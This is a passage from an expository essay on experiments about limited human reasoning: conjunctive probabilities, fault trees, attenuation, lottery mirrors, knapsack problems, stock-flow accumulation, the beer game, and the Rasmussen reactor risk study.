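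The error also had little effect on the chance of winning, since a person who did not multiply 0.9 by itself seven times gave up only two percentage points. The bets show the direction of the error but not its size. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny measured the size in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (2013), with 29 students in Basel, most of whom had taken a statistics course. The students watched a computer draw marbles from five boxes, then estimated the probability of drawing a given marble from one box and a given pair from two boxes, with a bonus for accuracy. They overestimated the probability of the pairs by an average of 18 percentage points. About half their estimates for pairs were incoherent, because they gave the pair a higher probability than one of its members.

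They then watched the same number of additional draws. Their estimates for single boxes became more accurate, and they got better at ranking the pairs from likely to unlikely, but they still overestimated the pairs by 17 points, so learning more about the single boxes had not reduced the error in combining them. Nilsson and colleagues found that for most students a weighted average of the two probabilities, with more weight on the lower one, predicted the answers better than multiplication did. With a weight of 0.8 on the lower number, probabilities of 50 and 80 per cent combine to give 56 per cent, but the correct answer is 40.

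In a second experiment, participants had memory aids that displayed the probabilities of the single events. The overestimation shrank, and more of the answers looked like products of those probabilities. The aids probably worked by freeing people to combine the probabilities rather than by supplying facts they had forgotten, since better knowledge of the single boxes had not helped in the first experiment.

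Tversky and Kahneman applied this to plans and machines. A plan succeeds only if every step does. If it has ten independent steps, each with a 95 per cent chance of success, it will succeed 60 per cent of the time, but a planner who judges it by its steps will expect a figure nearer 95. A machine with 200 essential parts, each with a one in a thousand chance of failing, will break down 18 per cent of the time, but an inspector who judges it by its almost perfect parts will underestimate that risk.

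### The branches left off the tree

Bar-Hillel's participants knew every way to win or lose, but someone who assesses a real machine must first list the ways it could fail. Engineers often do this with a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the causes of a failure into branches. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested what happens when branches are missing.

Fischhoff and his colleagues asked students why a car might fail to start, and had them divide the probability among the branches of a tree of possible causes. The first group saw the full tree, which had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems", and gave the seventh 8 per cent. A second group saw a tree without the starting system, the ignition and vandalism, to which the first group had given a total of 39 per cent. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", which should have risen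 to 47 per cent but rose only to 14. A third group saw a tree without the battery, the fuel system and the engine. Their last branch should have risen to 61 per cent but rose only to 23. Both groups gave most of the missing probability to the branches they could still see.

Students may know little about cars, so Fischhoff and his colleagues also tested mechanics, who had an average of 15 years' experience. Those who saw the full tree gave a total of 44 per cent to the starting system, the ignition, vandalism and other problems. Those whose tree lacked the first three gave only half as much, 22 per cent, to "all other problems", though they did better than the students who saw the same tree. Mechanics know that ignitions fail, so those with the shorter tree either did not think of the omitted causes or did not give them their full weight.

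Other researchers have offered different explanations. People may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important, which would be a reasonable inference. Edward Hirt and John Castellan argued in 1988 that people may redefine the remaining branches, for example by counting a faulty ignition under "battery". Craig Fox and Robert Clemen proposed in 2005 that people start by dividing the probability equally among the branches and then adjust too little. An equal division gives each branch 14 per cent in a tree with seven branches and 25 per cent in a tree with four, which would explain why the probability given to "all other problems" rose, and why it rose so little. The error comes from limited reasoning only under this last explanation and the original one, that unlisted causes fail to come to mind.

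Doctors respond to lists in a similar way. In 1995, Donald Redelmeier and others gave doctors at Stanford the case of a young woman with abdominal pain and a list of possible diagnoses. When the list had two diagnoses and "none of the above", the doctors gave "none of the above" a probability of 50 per cent. When the list named three more diagnoses, those three and "none of the above" received a total of 69 per cent. The doctors probably didn't redefine the categories, since no doctor would count appendicitis as an ectopic pregnancy. They might still have taken the longer list as a hint that the added diagnoses were likely.

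Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler turned these findings into support theory in 1994. The theory attaches probabilities to descriptions of events instead of to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, s, which is the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose that a description A covers two separate cases, A₁ and A₂. The theory's main assumption is that s(A) is at most s(A₁) + s(A₂), since naming the cases reminds people of evidence that the general description does not. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students judged that 58 per cent of deaths in the United States had natural causes. Other students estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their figures added up to 73 per cent.

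The theory accounts for the cars and the patients, but it wrongly implies that unpacking can never lower a judgement. Steven Sloman and colleagues showed in 2004 that the effect depends on which cases the question names. People give a lower probability for death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" than for death from disease. The general word makes them think of heart attacks and cancer, while the list draws their attention to rarer causes of death. Dasgupta and colleagues later found the same reversal, as their sampling model predicts. An inspector who lists the possible causes of a fire may therefore make readers think a fire is less likely if the list starts with unlikely causes such as lightning and arson by a rival.

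### Doubt and weak responses

These experiments compare groups who saw different descriptions. Others change a number in the problem and measure how far the answers move. In Enke and Graeber's model, people who are unsure of their own calculation shift their answers toward a middling default, so their answers should move too little when the number changes. Enke and Graeber tested this online with more than 3,000 people.

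Some participants priced lotteries, and others estimated the probability that a ball had come from a particular one of two bags. Suppose that 70 per cent of the balls in the first bag are red and 30 per cent in the second. If a computer has a 10 per cent chance of choosing the first bag and draws a red ball from whichever bag it chooses, the probability that the ball came from the first bag is 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.27), or 21 per cent. After answering, participants stated how certain they were that the best answer was within $1 of their price or within 2 percentage points of their probability. They expressed some doubt about more than 80 per cent of the prices and more than 90 per cent of the probabilities.

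The more doubt people had, the closer their answers were to the middle. Enke and Graeber divided the answers into quarters, from least to most doubt, and the answers in each quarter changed less with the true probabilities than those in the quarter before. In lottery choices made with no doubt, the median price showed essentially none of the usual distortion. People with more doubt were also less consistent when they met the same problem again.

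A bored participant might be both unsure and unresponsive, so these correlations cannot show that difficulty is the cause. Enke and Graeber therefore made some of the problems harder without changing the odds. For example, they replaced a plain probability with an algebraic expression, or split one lottery into several stages. Participants became less sure, and their answers moved further towards the middle. This is nearly a pure fixed-facts test, because anyone who worked out the expression would be back at the easier problem.

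Enke, Graeber and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Attenuation*, looked for the same pattern in 31 experiments with 8,200 people, on subjects well beyond lotteries, including saving, taxes, voting, fairness and forecasting. In a typical experiment, they changed one number, such as the wage for a task, over eleven rounds and measured how much people's decisions changed. In 93 per cent of the experiments, people with more doubt responded less, and no experiment gave a significant result in the opposite direction. As doubt rose from 0 to 50 per cent, the response fell by a third on average.

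Slow or careless people do not seem to account for most of this. When Enke and colleagues looked only at how doubtful each person was overall, the fall was about three-quarters smaller, so much of the effect must come from the same person finding some rounds harder than others. People had little doubt in rounds where the answer was obvious, such as choosing how hard to work for a wage of zero, and they responded more strongly near those rounds.

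In most of these experiments, only the participant could say what the best decision was. For example, a person who works only slightly more for a much higher wage may want the free time. But in eight experiments the best response was computable, and people still responded too weakly.

Raising the stakes tenfold made no meaningful difference. This result fits poorly with the resource-rational account, which predicts that people think more when more money depends on it. But the original stakes were small, and even ten times as much may have been too little to make hard thinking worthwhile. The experiments also changed only one number at a time, and Enke and colleagues point out that people are often too sensitive to irrelevant details. A nuclear inspector with hundreds of readings to consider could easily ignore an important one and overreact to an irrelevant one.

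People who report low confidence in a choice often do not mean that they could have chosen better. When Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) asked people what they meant, in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, some feared that a sensible gamble would turn out badly, and others barely preferred one option to the other. The researchers also found that low confidence went with weaker responses in tasks without risk but with stronger responses in choices between lotteries. Stated doubt is therefore a rough guide to whether a person has reasoned badly, and Enke and Graeber's harder versions of the problems are better evidence than the correlations with confidence.

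### Boxes of money

Even when people know the odds of a lottery, they tend to pay more than the expected value of $2.50 for a 10 per cent chance of $25, and less than the expected value of $22.50 for a 90 per cent chance of it. Their attitude to risk reverses with losses, so they tend to pay too much to avoid an unlikely loss and too little to avoid a likely one. Economists call these four tendencies the fourfold pattern. Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, attributes them to the way people weigh probabilities, and many economists have treated those weights as part of people's tastes. The theory also describes loss aversion, a tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains.

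In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) tested how much of this behaviour would remain without risk. He described each lottery as 100 boxes of money, and the participant would receive the contents of one box chosen at random. In one lottery, 10 boxes held $25 and 90 were empty. He then offered the same boxes under another rule, which he called a mirror. The participant would receive the total in all the boxes divided by 100, which is $2.50 for certain. Because the mirror involves no risk, a taste for risk could not explain why someone would value it at $4.

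In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online priced both versions of twelve lotteries. In each row of a list, they chose between the boxes and a fixed sum that rose by a dollar a row, and the row where they switched gave their price. The fourfold pattern was 97 per cent as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and loss aversion was 80 per cent as strong. Participants who distorted the mirrors most also tended to distort the lotteries most (correlation 0.62). Oprea concluded that much of what economists had taken for attitudes to risk was a mistake people make when a value is hard to work out.

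In another version, Oprea made the arithmetic easier by replacing the 100 boxes with 4, so that a 75 per cent chance became three full boxes out of four. The results hardly changed, so difficult arithmetic does not seem to explain the errors. He suggests that people avoid the effort of even setting up the problem. Students who stood to win five times as much made smaller errors in both versions, but they were also a different group of people, so the higher pay may not be the reason.

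Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu offered a simpler explanation in February 2025. Participants had answered four questions about how lotteries paid before pricing them, and four about how mirrors paid before pricing those. Wu (2025), in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*, summarizes their finding that 75 per cent of participants got at least one question wrong. The other 25 per cent largely priced the mirrors correctly and the lotteries as prospect theory predicts. On the blog Data Colada, Simonsohn added that 21 per cent of all participants gave incoherent prices, such as paying more for a 10 per cent chance of $25 than for a 90 per cent chance. In earlier experiments by other researchers, about 3 per cent did.

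The critics argue that confusion can produce the fourfold pattern, because some participants may have mistaken the mirrors for lotteries and others may have answered more or less at random. Random prices between $0 and $25 average $12.50, which is far too high when ten boxes are full and far too low when ninety are.

Oprea (2025), *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, mainly argues that the critics' result depends on using the median. Among participants with no wrong answers, the median participant priced the mirrors correctly, but the average price was still wrong in the direction of the fourfold pattern, and the correlation between mirrors and lotteries was as strong as before. Oprea also objects to treating the questions as an exam. He wrote them as training, and participants had to correct each wrong answer before continuing. The share of participants who made a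 mistake fell by more than half over the mirror questions.

In *“Complexity” 2*, Simonsohn (2025) defends the median by pointing out that only about 3 per cent of these participants priced the mirror with ten full boxes near the average. Oprea's *Reply to Data Colada* accepts that the median is a reasonable statistic but argues that it hides a strong bias, since people were three times as likely to err in the direction prospect theory predicts as in the opposite direction.

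That ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because pure guessing could produce a ratio of three to one. A price picked at random would be too high nine times out of ten for ten full boxes, and three times out of four for twenty-five. In a July 2025 revision, the critics added that guessing could also produce the correlation, because a person who guesses at mirrors probably guesses at lotteries too.

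Both sides agree that people who do not work out a value tend to answer near the middle of the range. Oprea calls this a response to complexity and Simonsohn calls it measurement error. They disagree about whether participants in the earlier lottery experiments, which were easier to follow, were doing the same thing. For understanding how limited reasoning causes errors, the important distinction is whether a participant misunderstood the rule or failed to apply it. Someone who thinks that a mirror pays out one random box may have reasoned well from that mistaken belief, whereas someone who knows the rule and doesn't bother to apply it has made the sort of error the experiment was meant to find.

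Later experiments have produced conflicting results. According to Oprea, Ferdinand Vieider found that people chose between two options in almost the same way whether the options were mirrors or lotteries. Wu ran a similar experiment and found large differences. *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, from July 2025, reports that 55 per cent of participants valued ninety boxes of $25 below ten such boxes. Participants who avoided this mistake priced the mirrors much more accurately. The 55 per cent figure is much higher than Simonsohn's 21 per cent for incoherent prices, but it supports the same conclusion.

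The largest study so far favours the critics. Bernheim and colleagues collected more than 74,000 decisions from over 4,000 people and checked whether each person understood each task. They studied two other peculiarities of choice under risk, reluctance to take small gambles with good odds and the common ratio effect. In the common ratio effect, a person prefers $3,000 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but when both chances are divided by four, prefers a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. Both peculiarities remained strong in real lotteries. In versions without risk, both became much weaker once Bernheim and colleagues excluded people who had not noticed that there was no risk.

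As of March 2026, Oprea's claim that people misprice lotteries mainly because lotteries are hard to evaluate looks doubtful. But Bernheim and colleagues also found that many people who showed no misunderstanding of the riskless tasks still chose a plainly worse option. Confusion explains a good part of the errors in these experiments, and limited reasoning may explain the rest.

### Packing a knapsack

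Nobody had an independent measure of how hard the boxes were to value, which is one limitation of using them. Computer science can provide such a measure for other tasks. In the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, a person must choose the most valuable selection from a set of items, each with a weight and a value, without exceeding a weight limit.

Suppose the limit is 10 kilograms and there are three items. One weighs 6 kilograms and is worth $30, and each of the other two weighs 5 kilograms and is worth $22. A natural shortcut is to keep taking the item with the highest value per kilogram that still fits. Someone using this shortcut takes the $30 item first and then has no room for anything else. The best choice is the other two items, which together are worth $44.

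In 2016, Carsten Murawski and Peter Bossaerts gave 20 people eight such problems, each with ten to twelve items. They measured a problem's difficulty by how many items a solver has to choose by trial and error before the shortcut can correctly fill in the rest. The example above has a difficulty of one, because the shortcut finds the best selection if the solver starts with either of the $22 items. Fewer people found the best selection as difficulty rose. Only a minority found it at all, and those who did appeared not to realize that they had. One would expect this, because a person has to rule out all the other selections to be sure that one is the best.

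However, people earned slightly more on the harder problems, because a selection can be almost as valuable as the best one without resembling it. A satisficer can therefore do well at packing.

In experiments published in 2021, Juan Pablo Franco, with Murawski, Bossaerts and others, studied a yes-or-no version of the problem, in which no answer can be partly correct. Participants had to decide whether any selection of items reached a given value without exceeding the weight limit. This is easy when the target value is so low that almost any selection reaches it, or so high that plainly none does. The hard cases lie in a narrow band between these extremes, and an experimenter can roughly predict where from the target and the limit, without solving the problem. Participants spent longer on the problems in that band and still got more of them wrong.

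A second paper, from 2022, extended this to two other tasks. In one, participants decided whether a route through a set of cities could be shorter than a given length. The other was 3-SAT, the general form of the panel with ten switches. In all three tasks, measures of difficulty from computer science predicted how long people took and how often they were wrong.

These results partly answer the complaint that hardness theorems imply nothing about a single problem. Franco and his colleagues compared problems of similar size and found that those that are hard for computers were also hard for people. The groups were small, and problems near the band may be confusing for other reasons, such as having many selections that only just miss the target. The measures also predict how often people will be wrong, but not whether they will wrongly answer "yes" or "no". A single good selection proves that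 the answer is "yes", whereas "no" requires ruling out every selection, so someone who stops searching early and reports what she has found can be expected to err mainly by saying "no". If the question is whether any combination of faults could cause a meltdown, a wrong "no" means judging a dangerous plant to be safe.

### Time, tools and colleagues

Most of these participants worked alone, for minutes at most on each problem and with little at stake. An engineer assessing a power station has months, software and a team. A spreadsheet multiplies seven probabilities without error, and a laptop can try all 4,096 selections of twelve items almost instantly. So we can't use the 17 points by which students in Basel overestimated the probability of a pair of events to predict how wrong an engineer will be about a chain of events she has entered in a program.

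However, a program only works with the branches it receives. The mechanics' error was in the tree before anyone did any arithmetic, and better arithmetic would not have removed it from the final figure. When an expert's tools do the calculation, the remaining errors are likely to come from what she left out and from connections she did not notice.

Averaging several people's answers reduces random scatter but does not correct an error that most of them make. A majority of Bar-Hillel's participants chose the 48 per cent bet, so a vote would have chosen it too. A discussion might have gone better, because anyone who did the multiplication could have shown it to the others. Discussion helps in this way only when a correct answer is easy to recognize. In the knapsack experiments, the people who had found the best selection could not have convinced anyone else that it was the best, because they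 did not know this themselves.

Feedback also comes faster in some trades than in others. A mechanic finds out the same day whether the battery was to blame, while someone who estimates the chance of a meltdown may retire without seeing one. The mechanics had learned from thousands of such cases and still gave the missing causes half the weight they should have. But they worked from a single fault tree that someone else had drawn, and Fischhoff and his colleagues did not test how many of the missing branches a second mechanic would have restored with a day to think and many broken cars to examine.

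## Experiments with systems that change over time

Many systems that people have to judge change while people are thinking about them, unlike a bag of marbles or a fault tree, and this makes them harder to judge. A bathtub shows why. The water in the tub is a stock, a quantity that builds up or runs down. The water coming from the tap and going down the drain are its flows. The level rises whenever water enters faster than it leaves, even while someone is turning the tap down, and it holds steady only when the two flows are equal.

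A real bath also has feedback. Deep water drains faster than shallow water, so as the level rises, the outflow increases and the rise slows. A long hose between the tap and the tub would add a delay. If someone turned off the tap when the bath looked full, all the water still in the hose would run into the tub.

Stock-flow failure means misjudging how a quantity builds up from what flows in and out. Researchers first looked for it in the easiest setting they could devise, with one stock, two flows, and no feedback or delay.

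### How full is the bath?

Sweeney and Sterman (2000), in *Bathtub dynamics*, showed graduate students at MIT a picture of a tub holding 100 litres and a graph of its inflow and outflow over 16 minutes. The outflow was constant, and the inflow rose and fell in straight lines like the teeth of a saw. The students had to draw the water level. Sterman reports that only 36 per cent got it right, even with generous marking. Many drew a level with the same sawtooth shape as the flow. The figure depends heavily on the pattern, however. On the simplest version of the task, 83 per cent of MIT students were right, as Sterman (2009) notes in *Does formal system dynamics training improve people’s understanding of accumulation?*

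Students might fail such a test because they draw graphs badly, so Sterman devised a task that requires no drawing. *Why don’t well-educated adults understand accumulation?* (Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman, 2008) reports the results for 173 graduate students who had all studied calculus. They saw a graph of how many people entered and left a department store in each of 30 minutes. Of these students, 96 per cent could say when the most people entered and 95 per cent when the most people left, but only 44 per cent could say when the store was fullest and 31 per cent when it was emptiest.

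Neither answer requires arithmetic. More people entered than left until minute 13, so the store was fullest then. After that, more people left than entered, and the area between the two lines was twice as large as before, so the store was emptiest at the end.

A shorter version shows where people go wrong. The last column, which the students did not see, compares the number of people in the store with the number at the start.

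| Minute | Enter | Leave | Change since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | +1 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | +6 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | +7 |
| 4 | 14 | 12 | +9 |
| 5 | 9 | 8 | +10 |
| 6 | 9 | 7 | +12 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 | +12 |
| 8 | 7 | 9 | +10 |
| 9 | 4 | 13 | +1 |
| 10 | 7 | 11 | −3 |
| 11 | 10 | 15 | −8 |
| 12 | 8 | 12 | −12 |

Many people assume that the level rises and falls with the flow, a shortcut that Cronin and colleagues call the correlation heuristic. They would say that the store is fullest in minute 2, when it gains the most people, and emptiest in minute 9, when it loses the most. But the store gains six more people after minute 2, and at the end of minute 9 it still holds one more person than at the start. In the 30-minute version, 29 per cent of the students made the first mistake and 30 per cent made the second. Another 17 per cent said that the fullest minute could not be determined, and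 25 per cent said the same of the emptiest.

Cronin and colleagues also had 282 students draw the number of people in the store from one of eight pairs of flows. The right shape was drawn by 83 per cent of students when both flows were constant, but by only 19 per cent when the inflow followed an S-shaped curve. Of the wrong drawings, 71 per cent copied the shape of the inflow or of the difference between the flows.

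The same shortcut would lead a voter to think that a government reduces its debt by reducing its deficit, when a smaller deficit only makes the debt grow more slowly. In studies that Sterman describes, many people made this mistake about the climate. They had learned that greenhouse gas emissions were about double the rate at which natural processes removed the gases, but they still thought that steady emissions would stop the amount in the atmosphere from rising.

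### Changing everything except the flows

Cronin and colleagues then gave 271 students the 12-minute version as a line graph, a bar graph, a table or a paragraph of text. The bar graph may have helped a little, since 69 per cent of those who saw it knew when the store was fullest, against 52 per cent with the line graph. Tables and text did not help. The 52 per cent was also not reliably higher than the 44 per cent who answered correctly with the 30-minute graph, which had two and a half times as many numbers.

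A more familiar setting made no clear difference either. Some students answered questions about water in a bathtub or the distance between two cars instead of people in a store. But only 13 students answered the bathtub questions, too few to rule out a moderate benefit.

To test whether motivation mattered, the researchers told 32 undergraduates that they could leave once all their answers were right, and would otherwise have to stay for an hour. On the first attempt, 16 per cent correctly said when the store was fullest, compared with 19 per cent of a group with no such incentive. Those who were wrong heard only that they were wrong and tried again. Of the 27 who had missed the question, 4 got it right on the second attempt, about the same success rate as on the first. By the sixth attempt, 81 per cent had found the answer, and nobody else found it after that. Many of the students may have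 been trying one noticeable point on the graph after another, which would explain the slow progress.

The last variation was a warm-up exercise. An empty store gains ten people a minute and loses five, and the student writes down how many people are in it at the end of each minute for five minutes. The correct answers are 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25, but nearly half of 37 undergraduates got this wrong, most of them by writing 5 every time. None of the students who failed the warm-up could then say when a second store was fullest, but about half of those who passed it could.

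### What helps

Fischer and Gonzalez (2013), in *Seeing the forest for the trees predicts accumulation decisions*, suspected that asking about a particular minute makes people look for details. They gave 148 people online both the usual questions and new ones that asked whether the number of people in the store was increasing, decreasing or stable in each half of the graph. Correct answers rose from 20 to 57 per cent for the first half and from 16 to 77 per cent for the second.

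This overstates how much the wording helped. With three options, a third of guesses will be right. If everyone who did not know the answer guessed, about 36 per cent knew the first answer and 65 per cent the second. The new questions were also easier because nobody had to compare the sizes of two areas, and they came after two others that asked whether more people were entering or leaving, which is the comparison people need to make. Even so, many people who could not find the minute when the store was fullest could evidently tell that a store fills up when more people enter than leave.

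Fischer and Gonzalez also tried to change how people looked at the problem. Before the task, some participants described the overall shape of US states on a map, while others described the location of the capital or named something typical of the state. Among those who answered the usual questions first, describing the overall shape raised correct answers from 12 to 24 per cent on one question and from 7 to 18 per cent on the other, but neither increase was statistically reliable. Participants who began with the new questions showed no benefit.

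In *Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task format*, Fischer and Degen attribute errors on stock-flow problems to graphs and prominent numbers. They tested 277 people in Germany, and most solved the problems correctly when given them in words, with few or no numbers. People who reason well about a bath described in words may therefore fail to apply the same reasoning to a chart.

A course can also reduce these errors. In 2008, Sterman gave the drawing task to 167 MIT students in the ninth session of a course on system dynamics, the study of stocks, flows and feedback. Two earlier sessions and one assignment had dealt mainly with stocks and flows. In this class, 25 per cent drew the wrong shape, compared with 46 per cent of a very similar class that had done the task on its first day a year earlier. Only 13 per cent copied the shape of a flow, compared with 33 per cent of the earlier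 class. On the hardest patterns, 41 per cent of the 2008 class still drew the wrong shape.

Sterman's study is better evidence than most earlier ones. In one earlier study, a 90-minute class raised scores on a bathtub task from 36 to 54 per cent, but the second test was almost identical to the first, and 30 of the 94 students did not take it. Sterman's students took a new, unannounced test, but they took it in the classroom where they had just studied the subject, and he leaves open whether they would recognize a stock elsewhere.

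Knowing the field helps only to a limited extent. In *Effects of domain experience in the stock–flow failure*, Brunstein, Gonzalez and Kanter (2010) relabelled the store graph as fluid entering and leaving a patient's body. A third of the medical students knew when the patient had the most fluid, compared with 3 per cent of other students. In a version about blood glucose, only 6 per cent of the medical students were right, but that version may have been unfair to them because it treated two hormones, glucagon and insulin, as the inflow and outflow of glucose. Someone who understands these hormones could reasonably refuse to subtract one from the other.

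### A slow calculation, a wrong method or a misread question

These results make it unlikely that the errors come from a shortage of computing power. Gonzalez, Qi and colleagues (2017), in *Graphical features of flow behavior and the stock and flow failure*, asked 957 people online which of the two areas between the lines on a store graph was larger. Participants were right about 98 per cent of the time, yet only 18 per cent then knew when the store was fullest and 13 per cent when it was emptiest. People who judged the areas more accurately did no better on the store questions. Almost everyone could compare the areas, but few saw that the store questions required it.

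Some people surely misread the question. A student who wrote 5 five times in the warm-up may have thought it asked for the change in each minute. In *Balancing Bathtubs in Math Class*, Jensen (2005) found that many first-term engineering students misunderstood some of her questions about such tasks. Some students who answered "can't be determined" may also have noticed that the graph does not show how many people were in the store at the start. Misreading is a weaker explanation for the drawings, where a dot marked the starting number and students had to continue the line from there.

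A wrong method best explains most of the errors. By the fixed-facts test this still counts as limited reasoning, because the right method follows from what it means to enter and leave a store. It differs from failure on the panel of switches, which a patient reader can overcome with more time, because these students had time to spare and many were confident of their wrong answers. All the MIT students had studied calculus, where accumulation is a central idea, so their trouble resembles that of the chess player who knows how the bishop moves but overlooks the checkmate.

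### Growth that feeds on itself

Exponential growth occurs when a stock feeds its own inflow, as when infected people infect others or interest earns more interest. The correlation heuristic works only for this pattern. If the net inflow grows exponentially, the stock eventually grows at the same rate, so both curves have the same shape. People who match the shapes correctly can still misjudge how far the curve will rise.

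A quantity that doubles every four months grows 64-fold (2⁶) in two years. In the first four months, it gains an amount equal to its starting value. Someone who assumes it will keep gaining that same amount every four months expects it to grow only 7-fold, about a ninth of the true figure. The same arithmetic matters for forecasts of AI progress, which a later section covers.

Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria gave people similar problems in 1975. In one, a pollution index stood at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, and people had to predict its value five years later. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is about 22,000. Adding the latest rise of 93 every year would give about 600. It was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value. Neither an explanation of exponential growth beforehand nor everyday experience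 with things that grow improved the predictions.

Wagenaar and Sagaria found that most predictions curved upwards rather than following a straight line. But they curved as if people had used too small an exponent, and this error is a form of attenuation. Someone who halved the exponent in the doubling example would expect 8-fold growth (2³) instead of 64-fold.

The direction of the error also depends on which points a person already knows. If she knows only the first four months, a straight line through them gives too low a figure for every later month. If she knows that the quantity was 1 at the start and 64 after two years, a straight line between those points gives 32.5 after one year, when the true figure is 8. She will then think most of the growth happened earlier than it did.

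Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast studied this bias in the United States in late March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. Participants tended to see the growth in cases as a straight line, conservatives more so than liberals. That difference could reflect motives or news sources as well as arithmetic. In two further experiments, instructions on how to avoid the error raised people's estimates of the virus's growth and their support for social distancing. These results are more encouraging than the 1975 ones, perhaps because the instructions were better or because people cared more about the answer.

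Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele ran a purer test later that year. An infection that grows by 26 per cent a day doubles every three days, so a logically omniscient reader would draw the same conclusions from either description. Schonger and Sele asked how many cases a slower spread would prevent. Most people greatly underestimated the number, but the error was smaller when growth was described in doubling times instead of daily percentages. When participants were asked how much time the slower spread would gain, the median answer was correct.

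A calculator would remove the error, but only for people who see a need for one. In 2017, Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff reported that people who misjudged compound growth were overconfident about their answers and so placed too little value on help. The attenuation experiments in the previous section used people's doubts to identify weak reasoning, and that method would miss many of these errors.

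### The water in the hose

People can learn to control a simple stock if they see the results of their choices immediately. Dutt and Gonzalez, in *Slope of Inflow Impacts Dynamic Decision Making*, asked 32 students to keep four gallons of water in a simulated tank for 100 rounds by adding or draining water while another inflow changed. The average level was 4.3 gallons when that inflow rose steadily and 5.9 when it fell steadily, although the total inflow was the same. Dutt and Gonzalez conclude that people find falling flows harder to understand. But the falling inflow began at ten gallons a round and the rising one at two, so mistakes made before the students had any practice had larger effects in the falling group. Students in both groups eventually learned to match the outflow to the inflow.

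Delay makes a system much harder to control. For example, a shopkeeper might need ten more cases of beer when deliveries take four weeks. If she looks only at her shelves and ignores the orders she has already placed, she will order ten cases every week until the first delivery arrives, and end up with forty.

In the beer distribution game, which John Sterman analysed in 1989, four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they fill orders from the player below and place their own with the player above, and the beer takes several weeks to arrive. A case in storage costs 50 cents a week, and a case that a player owes but cannot supply costs a dollar. Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that.

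The eleven teams in Sterman's analysis had average costs of $2,028. A simple ordering rule, with its settings chosen by computer, would have cost $204. The game's best strategy is hard to calculate, so the lowest possible cost may be smaller still. Customer orders rose by four cases a week, but orders at the factory rose by about 28 at their peak, then collapsed as the unwanted beer arrived. Sterman estimated that players gave beer on order about a third of the weight they gave beer in stock, when they should have weighted the two equally.

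Players usually blamed the customers, whose orders they imagined had swung up and down. Sterman sees the same habit in business. The technology company Cisco blamed the wider economy when it wrote off $2.2 billion of inventory in 2001, but Sterman cites evidence that Cisco's own ordering, pricing and credit policies were central to the boom and collapse in demand.

In the original game, only the retailer sees what customers buy, so the results can't separate poor reasoning from missing information. Rachel Croson, Karen Donohue, Elena Katok and Sterman addressed this in experiments they published in 2014. Customers bought the same amount every week, and every player knew it. The teams could have done perfectly by ordering that amount each week, yet their orders still swung up and down, and most players still gave too little weight to beer they had ordered but not yet received. The swings shrank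 when computers following a known, sensible rule played the other roles. Some of the swings therefore came from reasonable doubts about what the other players would do, but players continued to neglect the beer on its way even without those doubts.

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner studied much larger systems. In his best-known experiment, 48 people each spent ten simulated years as mayor of a small town called Lohhausen. A computer model simulated the town's economy and public services, with far more variables than anyone could follow. Some mayors made the town prosper and others ruined it. The unsuccessful ones tended to jump from one problem to another and seldom checked the effects of their earlier decisions. In another simulation, people who improved farming and medical care in an imaginary African region often caused a famine years later, because the population outgrew its food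 supply.

These simulations are closer to real government than a department store is, but they are weaker evidence about reasoning. The mayors had to ask for most of their information, so a bad decision might come from a question they never asked. Nobody calculated the best possible outcome for Lohhausen either, so the mayors' results can't be compared with a benchmark like the $204. Dörner found that intelligence test scores hardly predicted success. Later researchers found a moderate link in smaller systems with clearer measures of success, so his result may partly reflect how hard it is to judge which mayor did well.

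## Failed risk assessments in engineering and finance

Some real systems provide a firmer test of people's judgement than Dörner's imaginary town did, because experts estimated the risk numerically beforehand and the systems then ran long enough for others to compare those estimates with what happened.

### A meltdown every 20,000 years

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission put Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, in charge of estimating the risk from American nuclear power stations. No American commercial reactor of the type he studied had melted down, so he could not estimate the risk by counting past meltdowns. His team spent three years and about four million dollars on the calculation, which appeared as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975).

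The team combined fault trees with event trees, which start from a failure such as a burst pipe and follow what happens as each safety system works or fails. They used the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators to find the probability of each path, and added up the paths that ended with melted fuel. The total was about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. They thought this figure might be wrong by a factor of five either way. They admitted they could not prove they had covered every accident, but thought it unlikely that they had missed an important one.

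The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, approved of the method but could not tell whether the result was too high or too low. They were sure only that the factor of five was too small. A reactor may have billions of possible paths from first fault to final outcome, so any team has to pick a manageable number and hope the rest add little to the risk.

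Lewis and colleagues found an error in how Rasmussen's team estimated the probability that three particular neighbouring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction, would all fail. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 times. If rods fail independently, all three fail once in a trillion times. If one failure in a hundred disables every rod, all three fail once in a million times. The team took the square root of the product of these two figures, which is one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The ordinary average of the same two figures is about one in two million, or 500 times as high.

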